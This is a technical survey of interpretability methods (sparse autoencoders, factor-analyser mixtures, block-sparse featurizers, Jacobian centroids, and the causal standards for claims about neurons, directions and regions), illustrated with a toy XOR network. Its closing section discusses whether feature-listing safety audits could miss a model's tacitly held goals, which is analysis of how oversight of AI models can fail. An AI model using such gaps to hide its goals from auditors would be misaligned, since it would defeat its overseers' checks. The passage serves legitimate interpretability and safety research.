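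An SAE could avoid this by using the same small group of features for every point on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. They call the opposite extreme *shattering*, where separate features cover separate parts of the curve. They tested five types of SAE on Llama and found a mixture of the two, which they call *dilution*, where many features covered overlapping parts of a curve. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, and so were active at every tenth year, while others indicated the decade. Reconstructing a curve well took many more features than the curve had dimensions.

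Curved shapes can also make steering less reliable. Goodfire trained a small model to predict images of a car moving through a valley, and the activations representing the car's position formed a curve. Moving an activation along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to an unrelated position where the line crossed the curve again.

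MFA handles curves better than single directions do in one respect. Eight clusters with one direction each can approximate the circle with eight short lines, so that no point on it is more than 0.04 from the nearest line. But the circle is still split into eight pieces, and a person has to discover that they belong together. One cluster with two directions could contain the whole circle, but training doesn't require MFA to find this solution.

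### Blocks of directions

Researchers at Goodfire propose keeping the SAE's sums but grouping the directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call the resulting method a *block-sparse featurizer*. It rebuilds an activation as

x̂ = D_1·z_1 + D_2·z_2 + … + D_G·z_G

where each D is a block of several directions and each z lists the strengths of the directions in that block. In the simplest version, only the few blocks with the longest z stay active. The strengths can be negative, which lets a block cover both sides of the origin. One block with two directions can hold the whole circle from the example, with z = (cos θ, sin θ). The length of z shows that the concept is present, and the angle θ shows which value it has.

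InceptionV1's curve detectors provide a test on a real network. The neurons and the SAE features each responded to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block of 16 directions responded to every orientation. As a curve rotated through a full circle, the block's output traced a closed loop. Most of the variation in the output came from patterns that repeated once, twice or three times per rotation. The pattern that repeated twice explains why some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees.

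Fel and colleagues also compared blocks with SAEs by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. The total covers which parts are active, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Grouping directions into blocks greatly reduces the bits needed to specify the active parts. Choosing 12 directions out of 3,000 takes about 110 bits, whereas choosing 4 blocks out of 1,000, with three directions each, takes about 35. In DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Blocks with 16 directions available used only about three on average.

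### Choosing one region or adding several

Blocks and MFA differ on whether an activation can contain several concepts at once. MFA assumes that each activation comes from one cluster. The responsibilities add up to 1 because they are the probabilities that the activation came from each cluster, so they cannot represent two concepts being present together. This is a precise version of the objection that readers raised to the polytope lens in 2022, when they asked how regions could combine a duck with sunshine.

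Suppose "duck" contributes (3, 0) to an activation and "sunny" contributes (0, 3), so a photograph of a sunny duck gives (3, 3). If the clusters have their means at (3, 0) and (0, 3), the closest weighted average of the means to (3, 3) is (1.5, 1.5). To describe the sunny duck, MFA needs a third cluster or an offset that happens to point toward (3, 3). Shafran and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that MFA assigns an activation unlike any in the training data to the best available cluster, even if that cluster fits badly.

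Fel and colleagues measured the effect with artificial activations. They created 128 structures, half straight lines and half curved shapes or flat disks, and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They scored each method by how much of a structure's variation its best-matching part could reconstruct. The SAE could use as many directions as the structure needed.

| Method | Average score |
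|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |
| MFA, adding several clusters' subspaces | 0.88 |

The last row gives the score when several of the subspaces learned by MFA can contribute to one activation. The score rises from 0.38 to 0.88, so the subspaces were useful, and MFA failed mainly because it used only one for each activation.

This test favours blocks, because the researchers built the activations as sums, as a block-sparse featurizer assumes. MFA would have an advantage if real activations mostly fell into separate clusters. There is some reason to expect sums in language models, since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but the added parts may not correspond to concepts. Bhalla and colleagues use the same model of activations and present it as a working assumption.

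Two of the critics have worked on regions themselves. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the MFA paper and the block paper, and Lee Sharkey, who co-led the polytope lens work, also co-wrote the block paper. The main MFA experiments used language models, while Fel and colleagues tested blocks on networks that recognise or generate images and did not run the RAVEL, MCQA or text-steering tests on which MFA did well. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun expect that other kinds of model will need their own versions of the method, and that blocks will not suit every case.

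## Features found in the local maps of regions

Mixture models and blocks of directions describe an activation by its position, not by the local map that the network applies there. In 2026, researchers proposed the *linear centroids hypothesis*, which summarises each region's local map as one vector and treats directions among these vectors as features. The vector comes from an older theory of how networks divide up their inputs.

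### Splines and power diagrams

A *spline* is a function made of simple pieces that join without gaps. Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk proved in *Mad Max* (2018) that a large class of neural networks are splines. With activation functions such as ReLU, each layer consists of *max-affine splines*, which calculate several linear rules and return the largest result. ReLU returns the larger of the neuron's total and zero. The slopes and constants of the rules determine where the pieces meet. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) reviews a decade of work on networks as splines, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still draws on this view.

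Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, showed that the regions of a single layer form a *power diagram*. This is a variation on a simpler idea, in which each point of a space belongs to the nearest of several centres, as each house on a map might belong to the nearest school. A power diagram also gives each centre a number r, its radius, and assigns a point x to the centre μ with the smallest value of

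‖x − μ‖² − r

A larger radius lets a centre claim points that are further away.

For a layer of ReLU neurons, a region's centre is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are on. Its radius is ‖μ‖² plus twice the sum of those neurons' biases. Substituting these values gives

‖x − μ‖² − r = ‖x‖² − 2·(sum of the outputs that the region's local map gives for x)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so x goes to the region whose local map gives the largest sum. The layer assigns x to the same region, because ReLU sets each neuron's output to the larger of its total and zero, and maximising each output also maximises their sum.

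The first layer of the XOR network, with h1 = ReLU(s) and h2 = ReLU(s − 1), has four candidate patterns.

| Pattern (h1, h2) | Sum of outputs | Centre | Radius | Where it has the largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | s below 0 |
| 10 | s | (1, 1) | 2 | s from 0 to 1 |
| 11 | 2s − 1 | (2, 2) | 6 | s above 1 |
| 01 | s − 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | nowhere |

The patterns 10 and 01 have the same centre, but 01 has a smaller radius, so its region is empty. The centre (1, 1) has s = 2, so it lies outside the region it defines, as is common in power diagrams.

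Balestriero and colleagues also point out that a layer of 128 ReLU neurons can have 2¹²⁸ centres, yet it finds the right one by checking the signs of only 128 totals. But changing one neuron's weights moves many centres at once, so training cannot in general adjust one region without changing others.

Each later layer divides the existing regions further, using a separate power diagram inside each one. One can still calculate a centre and a radius for the network as a whole, but Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that these do not reconstruct the regions. For example, the XOR network's output follows the rule s − 0.5 in region 101, 1.5 − s in region 111, and 0 in the other three. Choosing the rule with the largest result would put every input with s below 1 in region 111 and every input with s above 1 in region 101, which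 is the wrong way round, and would remove the three regions where z is off. This happens because the network subtracts h2, so it no longer always applies the rule with the largest result.

### The Jacobian centroid

When a network, or part of one, has several outputs, the weights of its local map form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. This matrix of derivatives is the Jacobian, J. The *Jacobian centroid* is the sum of its rows,

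μ = Jᵀ·1

where 1 stands for a list of ones. Unlike a cluster mean, it is not an average of activations. It equals the derivative of the sum of the outputs, so backpropagation, the standard method for calculating derivatives in a network, gives it in one pass and never has to build the whole matrix.

The XOR network has a single output, z, so its Jacobian has one row, which is the centroid. The centroid is (1, 1) in region 101 and (−1, −1) in region 111, the two regions where exactly one input is on. It is (0, 0) in regions 000, 100 and 110.

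The three regions without the feature therefore all have their centroid at (0, 0), even though 110 lies on the far side of the plane from the other two. The two regions with the feature have centroids of the same length that point in opposite directions. Black and colleagues' rule would not group these two regions, although both centroids lie on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), away from the origin. No single threshold along that line separates them from the other regions, because (0, 0) is halfway between them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose strengths cannot be negative, would need one direction for the side where z rises and another for the side where it falls.

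Adding up the rows also loses information. Suppose a classifier has one score for "exactly one input is on" and another for "both inputs agree", and in some region their weights are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The classifier responds strongly to its inputs there, but its centroid is (0, 0). This could matter in practice, since Walker and colleagues note that centroids can be zero under cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which depends only on the differences between scores.

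### Features as directions among centroids

Under the linear centroids hypothesis, features are directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, but in the space of centroids instead of activations. A centroid describes how the next part of the network responds to the activation that reaches it. In a ReLU network, all inputs in a region share one centroid, so this account of features still depends on regions, but researchers can find the directions with existing tools such as SAEs and linear probes.

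In the formal version of the hypothesis, a feature is a collection of regions whose boundaries are nearly parallel. The centroids of such regions lie close to a line. At a first-layer neuron's boundary, the centroid changes by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, so crossing several parallel boundaries moves the centroid back and forth along a single line. The same holds for later neurons if one uses their effective weights on the input. In the XOR network, all four boundaries are parallel, and as s increases the centroid goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then to (−1, −1), and back to (0, 0).

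If the boundaries are only roughly parallel, the centroids drift off the line, but the drift is provably limited. If the cosine of the angle between any two boundaries' perpendiculars is at least 1 − ε, each crossing moves the centroid sideways by at most about √(2ε) times the length of the step. For ε = 0.01, which allows angles of up to about 8 degrees, the limit is about 14% of the step's length.

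This definition handles XOR better than the one from the polytope lens, because the regions of a feature can have very different local maps as long as the maps differ along one line. However, the proof shows only that regions with parallel boundaries have centroids near a line. Only experiments can show whether the concepts people care about have parallel boundaries. The proof also allows a feature of a later layer to form several lines when traced back to the input, one for each region that the earlier layers create. A person might then have to work out which lines belong together.

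In one example, a small ReLU network was trained to tell whether a point in the plane lies inside a star. Near each edge of the star, the region boundaries ran roughly parallel to the edge, and the centroids lay along lines. The centroids were at first arranged much like the input points, and the lines formed gradually during training. Neurons in the second hidden layer marked out three broad sectors outside the star, and neurons in the third layer traced its edges. The results were similar for a bowtie and for a Reuleaux triangle, which has curved sides. All these shapes have a clear outline for the boundaries to follow, but it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for a concept such as irony.

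### When a separation counts as a feature

Under the hypothesis, a network must both extract a feature from its input and use it to produce the output. The supporting lemma is that linear separation in a layer is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

A linear probe can separate two inputs that the network treats the same. The first layer of the XOR network sends the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the points (0, 0) and (2, 1), which a linear probe could separate perfectly. But the later layers remove this difference, and the output is 0 for both. The centroid of the whole network is (0, 0) for both inputs, which correctly suggests that the network does not treat them differently.

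The claim that separation is necessary is weaker, because it assumes that inputs with different features have different activation patterns. In the XOR network, s = 0.6 and s = 0.9 both fall in region 101 and have the centroid (1, 1), yet they give outputs of 0.1 and 0.4. If an output above 0.25 counts as a confident yes, the network distinguishes the two inputs without any neuron changing state.

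Adding a neuron that switches on when z exceeds 0.25 would create a new boundary at s = 0.75, and the two inputs would then have different patterns. So the assumption is reasonable for features that a later neuron turns into a yes or no. It does not suit graded quantities, or final decisions that depend on which of two scores is larger. The invented scores for cougar and cheetah, for example, swapped order in the middle of a region.

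### Tests on image models

If centroids reflect only what a network uses, they should omit properties that are visible in the input but irrelevant to the output. The researchers tested this with coloured images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Replacing activations with centroids suppressed the directions for features that the network did not use. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, because in a controlled task researchers know in advance which properties a network needs.

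The result depends on which part of the network the centroid describes. In the earlier network, where the neuron h3 = ReLU(x3) had no outgoing connections, the centroid of the whole network is zero for x3, but the centroid of the first layer alone would include x3 whenever h3 is on. A centroid can exclude a property the network doesn't use only if it covers the layers that discard that property.

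Another experiment estimated how many dimensions the centroids near a point occupy. The researchers trained a network on MNIST and made these estimates along a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another. The number should fall where boundaries are parallel, because the centroids then lie near a line. It fell further between a 3 and a 6 than between a 4 and a 9, which look more alike. The activations showed no such difference. This fits the idea that parallel boundaries separate distinct features, but the experiment compared only two pairs of digits.

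The largest tests on images used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The researchers collected centroids and activations from its last feed-forward block for photographs from Imagenette, a small set with ten classes. They trained one SAE on the centroids and another on the activations, and trained linear probes to recognise the classes from the SAE features. On new photographs, the probes were more accurate with the centroid features than with the activation features. More of the centroid features were also active on these photographs. This suggests that fewer of them were quirks of the training images, although a feature active on every image would be useless.

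For a photograph of a golf ball, the eight images with the most similar lists of active features all showed white golf balls with black text when centroids were used, but some of the balls were orange when activations were used. A single example like this is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

The researchers then compared the DINOv2 features with those of DINOv3 by finding the closest match for each one. Most centroid features had a close match, but many activation features had cosine similarities of only around 0.4, where 1 would be an identical direction. The researchers expect better models to keep and refine the features of earlier ones, so they concluded that the poorly matched features were artefacts. Low similarity does not prove this, because two models can represent the same feature in different coordinates. The comparison is meaningful only to the extent that the two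 models' coordinates correspond.

### Centroids that resemble the input

The centroid for a whole image classifier has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture. Balestriero and colleagues noted in 2019 that this amounts to a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels to which a network is most sensitive. In ConvNeXt-L, a large image classifier, the 2026 researchers found that the centroid looked somewhat like the input photograph. Averaging the centroids of many slightly altered copies of the photograph made the picture much clearer. It was clearer still for a version of the network trained to resist adversarial inputs, while networks with random weights gave nothing recognisable. The comparison with random weights is a useful check because earlier critics had found that some saliency methods give similar pictures for trained and untrained networks.

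Walker and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the resemblance. They proved that if training data are sparse and the size of each local map is limited, the best classifier varies only along the direction of each training input. Its Jacobian at an input x is then c·xᵀ, where c has one number per class, and its centroid is x multiplied by the sum of those numbers. *GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) had already compared centroids with their inputs during training. In the later work, a training penalty that encourages this alignment shortened the delay before networks did well on new data. On MNIST with cross-entropy, the delay fell from 2,070 passes through the data to 329.

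A centroid that looks like its input photograph shows that the network is sensitive to those pixels, but not that it has grouped them into a concept. If every centroid were a scaled copy of its input, directions among centroids would be directions among inputs, and the network would add almost nothing to them. Walker and colleagues interpret perfect alignment between centroids and inputs as a sign that the network has found no structure connecting its training examples. In their experiments, showing a network more altered copies of its training images reduced the alignment, while making the network larger increased it.

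### Tests on language models

In 2023, Clement and Joseph found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that helps the model predict the word "an". They found it by changing the neurons of one layer one at a time and observing the effect on the model's answer. The 2026 researchers tested whether centroids would pick out the same neuron. They measured how far the centroid μ moves when one interferes with a neuron:

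score = average of ‖μ − μ′‖ / ‖μ‖

Here μ′ is the centroid after the change, and the average covers many points close to the original activation. In region 111 of the XOR network, for example, removing h2 changes the centroid from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), so h2 scores 2.83/1.41 = 2. Removing h1 turns the output off and changes the centroid to (0, 0), so h1 scores 1. In region 110 the centroid is zero, so the score is undefined, even though removing h2 there would turn the output on.

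For GPT-2 Large, the researchers used a prompt about picking fruit that calls for "an" as the next word, and sampled 256 points around the activation. The known neuron scored higher than about 99.8% of the 5,120 neurons in its layer, so around ten scored at least as high. The ranking changed little when they varied the size of the neighbourhood. The method quickly shortens the list of candidates, but finding the right one would still require changing the remaining neurons individually. The researchers also knew which neuron to look for, and they report only this case.

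They also trained probes on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe was the direction from the average of one group of examples to the average of another. The training examples were non-factual texts that ended in a word to which the model gave either a high or a low probability. The researchers then used the probes to separate true statements from false ones in other data sets. Probes built from centroids did this better than probes built from activations.

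The researchers infer that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement rather than the concept of truth. A simpler explanation is that true statements tend to sound more plausible than false ones, and the centroid probe detects plausibility better. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the probes on false statements to which the model assigns high probability and true ones to which it assigns low probability.

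The researchers report that extracting centroids takes about 10–15% longer than extracting activations. Their timings for the image models support this, with 8.7 seconds instead of 7.8 for DINO and 881 instead of 771 for the MNIST experiment. For the Llama probes, however, extracting centroids took 2,329 seconds instead of 470, almost five times as long. They consider even this increase minor compared with the other resources needed to run such a model.

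### The missing radii

The researchers name the radii as their study's main omission. A centroid contains the weights of a local map but not its constants, which appear only in the radius. Two regions with the rules s − 0.5 and s + 3 therefore have the same centroid, even though their outputs differ by 3.5 for the same s.

This gap affects the stable regions found in language models. In the invented example of two plateaus with outputs of 0 and 1, both centroids are 0, so a search for directions among centroids could not distinguish the plateaus, although their radii are different (0 and 2). If meanings correspond to plateaus, the constants may contain much of the information a researcher wants, while the centroids mostly mark the boundaries between plateaus.

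Adding the radius would not restore everything, because the radius uses the sum of the constants just as the centroid uses the sum of the rows. A classifier whose two scores are 1 and 0 on one plateau, and 0 and 1 on the next, would have the same centroid and radius on both. Researchers could avoid this by calculating a separate vector and constant for each output, though this would take more computation.

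### Smooth activation functions and attention

Most language models have no exact linear regions, but one can still calculate centroids for them because any smooth function has a Jacobian. In these models, the Jacobian describes the network only approximately, for small changes around one input, and nearby inputs have slightly different centroids instead of sharing one.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, give a reason to expect that regions remain a useful guide. They imagine that the input to a ReLU neuron comes from one of two bell-shaped clouds, one for "on" and one for "off". Choosing the more probable cloud gives the usual on/off state. Using the probability of the "on" cloud instead gives a *soft activation pattern*, much like the responsibilities in a mixture of factor analysers. If the neuron's total is t, this probability is

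σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

and the output is t·σ(t), a smooth function known as the sigmoid gated linear unit. A setting β controls how sharp the choice is, by replacing σ(t) with σ(t·β/(1 − β)). The result is the *swish* function, which other researchers had found by trial and error. As β approaches 1 it becomes ReLU, and as β approaches 0 it becomes a straight line.

| Neuron's total | ReLU state | Soft state, β = 0.5 | Soft state, β = 0.9 |
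|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

A soft state differs noticeably from an on/off state only near the boundary, where it shows how uncertain the assignment is. This difference matters more for language models in which many neurons have totals close to zero for a typical input.

GELU, the smooth function in GPT-2, behaves much like swish. When the 2026 researchers replaced ReLU with GELU in the network for the star, the arrangement of the centroids barely changed. They also trained a network with GELU from the start and found the same lines. These networks had only two inputs, so these results do not show how good the approximation is in a large model.

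Attention is a harder case because it multiplies two weighted sums of the input to compare them, then multiplies the result by a third. It is therefore not a smoothed version of a piecewise linear function. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (2024) shows that replacing softmax, attention's smooth weighting step, with ReLU makes attention piecewise cubic. Stacking layers raises the degree to 9 after two layers and 27 after three.

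On a cubic piece, the slope changes even when the input crosses no boundary. For example, the slope of x³ is 3 at x = 1 and 12 at x = 2. A centroid therefore describes a single input instead of the whole region. Llama's feed-forward blocks have a milder version of this problem, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

The tests on GPT-2 Large and Llama avoided attention by taking centroids across one feed-forward block at a time. Such a centroid shows how that block responds to an activation, but not whether later layers use the response. Walker and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and calculated centroids for the whole model, including its attention. The centroids came to align with the model's inputs, and this alignment correlated with how well the model handled sums it had not seen.

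## How the choice of unit changes an interpretability claim

Centroid probes separated true statements from false ones in Llama, but that result alone did not show which property of the statements the model represented. Descriptions of neurons, directions and regions have similarly gone beyond the results behind them. How far a description goes beyond its evidence depends partly on the unit, because evidence that is enough for a claim about a neuron may not be enough for the same claim about a set of regions.

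### What different kinds of evidence support

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is for associations, such as "these activations predict refusal". The middle rung is for effects of interventions, such as "changing these activations changes how often the model refuses". The top rung is for counterfactuals about a particular case, such as "the model would have refused this prompt if this activation had been different".

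Evidence for one kind of claim does not justify a stronger one. An accurate probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they are *the* mechanism for it. The clusters that Black and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and the difference in boundary density between classes are associations. Janiak and colleagues' mixtures of activations and Shafran and colleagues' steering tests are interventions.

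Joshi and colleagues had a language model rate 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well researchers' wording matched their evidence. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of cases. The findings behind those claims may still be correct. The ratings treat "encodes" as a top-rung word, although many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can decode something. Excusing claims that overreach only through conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", lowers the figure to 47%. The ratings are also uncertain, since agreement about the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, when seven language models rated the same claims.

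The definition of a feature also affects what researchers still have to show. If a feature is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, it helps to reconstruct activations, but a different dictionary might reconstruct them equally well. If it is a node in a circuit, an intervention has usually shown that the circuit affects some behaviour, but another circuit might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation and treat its meaning as a separate question. Neurons and directions fit this definition, but most sets of regions do not.

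### Five claims about four units

The table shows what a researcher would need to establish for five common claims.

| Claim | Neuron | Ensemble | Direction | Set of regions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network has a feature for X | The label predicts when the neuron is off as well as when it is on | A fixed rule about the members tracks X better than the same rule for random groups | Values along it track X on unseen examples | A grouping rule chosen without the labels picks out X | Looking only at the strongest examples |
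| The feature is located here | Later layers use this neuron for X | The members affect the output together | Later layers use this direction and not just a correlated one | Crossing the set's outer border changes the output, and crossing inner borders does not | Assuming that the network uses whatever a probe can decode |
| Removing it removes the behaviour | The result holds for several replacement values | Removing the members together does more than removing random groups of the same size | The edit leaves the rest of the activation alone and uses a normal route to the output | Moving an activation out of the set removes the behaviour and little else | Assuming that a component represents whatever its removal disrupts |
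| The network has no feature for Y | No neuron tracks Y, which leaves the other units open | No rule about any group tracks Y | No direction in any relevant layer tracks Y | Inputs that differ in Y share a region | Treating a failed search as proof |
| The finding holds on new inputs | The label also works on different kinds of data | The same members and threshold still work | The same direction and threshold still work | The grouping rule places unseen regions correctly | Testing only on more data of the same kind |

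### Whether a label fits

Researchers often label a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses six pictures to show how this can go wrong: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets activates on the first three. The last column of the table gives the number of pictures that both have the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

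| Label | Share of activating pictures with the label | Share of labelled pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap between the activating pictures and the pictures with a given label identifies "pet" as the right label because it penalises both labels that are too broad, such as "animal", and labels that are too narrow, such as "dog". Someone who looks only at the activating pictures can't rule out "animal", and someone who looks only at the pictures with the label can't rule out "dog".

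Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They took a correct label and either removed it from a random half of its examples or added it to random inputs until twice as many inputs had it. A good score should fall in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap, and two others that balance the two kinds of mistake. The share of activating inputs with the label never fell when they added false examples.

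Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on a mix of strongly activating and random inputs, a common way to save effort. A rank-based version of this shortcut did about as badly, and they list Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet among the studies that used it. Templeton and colleagues found that explanations predicted SAE features better than neurons, but their measure may have rewarded labels that were too broad.

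The same checks work for a set of regions, since an input is either in the set or not. In the XOR network, for example, the description "at least one input is on" is true of both binary inputs in the feature's regions, but it is also true of (1, 1), so the overlap is only two-thirds. The checks don't work, however, if someone chooses the regions after seeing the labels. When nearly every image has its own region, as on MNIST, they can get a perfect score on every measure by collecting the regions of all the images with a given label. Black and colleagues avoided this by clustering the activations before interpreting the clusters.

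### Where a feature is

A probe can find a feature in the right layer and still give the wrong direction. In the plane of h1 and h2, the four binary input pairs of the XOR network land on three points: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The pairs with exactly one of the two inputs on land on (1, 0). A probe with weights 1 and −c separates this point from the other two for any c above 1, so infinitely many probes are perfect, but the network uses c = 2.

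These probes disagree on other inputs. For (1, 0.4), h1 is 1.4 and h2 is 0.4. The network's score is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, above its threshold of 0.5, so z is on. A probe with c = 5 gives 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 and would classify the feature as absent. Joshi and colleagues call explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish an *equivalence class*. New inputs or interventions can shrink the class, but higher accuracy on the same four inputs cannot.

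An ensemble can fail in the same way. The rule "h1 is on and h2 is off" picks out the right binary inputs but misses (1, 0.4), where h2 is on. The pair of regions 101 and 111 includes this input, but locating the feature also requires finding out which region borders are edges of the feature. An input that crosses s = 1 switches h2 but stays inside the feature, whereas one that crosses s = 0.5 or s = 1.5 leaves it. A full activation pattern records all these switches but doesn't show which ones the feature depends on.

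*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. If a neuron seems to carry a feature, researchers should test whether other neurons carry it too, and if a group seems to carry it, whether a few members are enough. In the paper's example from neuroscience, researchers could still decode information about a task from the prefrontal cortex after leaving out all the neurons that individually responded to it. In sparse autoencoders, individual features can change between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. A claim about where a feature is located may therefore hold for the subspace but not for any single direction in it.

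### Removing a part

Deleting h2 from the XOR network changes a feature that h2 does not represent on its own. The score y becomes equal to h1, so z turns on for every sum above 0.5. The band for "exactly one input is on" becomes a half-plane for "at least one input is on", and the five regions become three.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Many researchers replace a neuron's value with its average instead of zero, as Arora and colleagues did in Llama. The average of h2 over the four binary inputs is 0.25. Holding h2 at 0.25 makes z turn on only for sums above 1, so the feature becomes "both inputs are on".

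The measure of performance matters too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a component's necessity for a behaviour as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component) / (original performance)

For the XOR network, with deleted neurons set to zero, this gives:

| Measure of performance | Necessity of h1 | Necessity of h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output when exactly one input is on | 1 | 0 |
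| Share of the four binary inputs classified correctly | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average output when exactly one input is on, minus the average for the other inputs | 1 | 1.5 |

h2 is irrelevant on the first measure but matters more than h1 on the last, so calling a neuron necessary means little without specifying the measure.

Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, one has to state its role and test a prediction that follows from it. If h2 cancels the response to large sums, setting it to zero should change the output only when the sum is above 1, and this is what happens.

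Larger networks can also compensate for damage. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later parts make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. If two neurons do the same job, deleting either one may change nothing, even though the network uses both. Sudden removal can also exaggerate a part's importance. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing a song area disrupted singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the area recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed circuits further along.

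Researchers can make a subtler mistake when the unit is a direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In an invented version of it, suppose neuron a is 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, but has no outgoing connections. Neuron b is always 0, although the output would respond if it changed. A third neuron carries the concept's effect to the output. A researcher takes an input without the concept, where (a, b) is (0, 0), and copies in the component along the direction (1, 1) from an input with the concept, where (a, b) is (1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because b is no longer 0, so the experiment appears to succeed, but the effect passes through b, which the network never uses by itself.

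Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

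Activation patterns could help catch such cases, because b would turn on even though it is off for all natural inputs. An unfamiliar pattern alone would not be sufficient warning, since nearly every new image has one, but it would be suspicious for a neuron to turn on if it is otherwise always off.

Edits with a sparse autoencoder need another precaution. If one replaces an activation x with an edited reconstruction, one also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. One can avoid this by adding only the intended change:

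x′ = x + D·(f′ − f)

Here D is the dictionary, and f and f′ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the edited activation may still be unlike any that occurs naturally.

A set of regions is harder to remove than a neuron, because deleting any neuron changes the boundaries of many regions. The closest equivalent to removing the set is to move an activation out of it and check what else has changed. Steering towards a cluster mean is a poor test because it also changes the rest of the activation.

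### Claims that a feature is missing

No neuron in the XOR network corresponds to "both inputs agree", but the direction with weights −1 and 2 on h1 and h2 does, and so does the set of regions 000 and 110. Someone who searched only the neurons would wrongly conclude that the feature is missing.

By contrast, the network has no feature for "x1 is on". The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every neuron the same value, so no unit after the input distinguishes them. In a large network, it is rarely possible to prove that a feature is absent. For instance, when a sparse autoencoder feature is inactive, a more specific feature may still carry the information. If features are regions, a claim of absence is almost never true, because some set of regions fits almost any label.

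Some AI safety plans involve listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, argues that these plans assume too much. Smith accepts a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many things as directions. The plans depend on a strong hypothesis, that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and on each direction having one meaning that people can understand. Finding many good examples of such directions supports the weak hypothesis but is little evidence for the strong one.

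Smith's main counterargument, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something *tacitly*, through the way it behaves, without any part that stands for it. A chess program may follow the rule for moving knights because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a deep search, without representing the reason anywhere. If a model's goals are like this, a complete list of its features would not include them, so finding features can prove that something is present but can't rule out anything else.

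Regions can describe tacit knowledge in one sense, because there is always a set of inputs on which a network follows a rule. But identifying this set does not explain how the network follows the rule. Smith makes a similar point about directions. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" does not explain whether it checks the alphabet or the grammar.

One commenter doubted that existing techniques could show whether the strong hypothesis was false or was true but involved features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but did not fit the directions account. Another commenter asked whether feed-forward layers were already such structures, and Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation. A commenter also defended directions for layers where a network both combines features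 and makes decisions based on them, because a decision boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith thought this was an empirical question.

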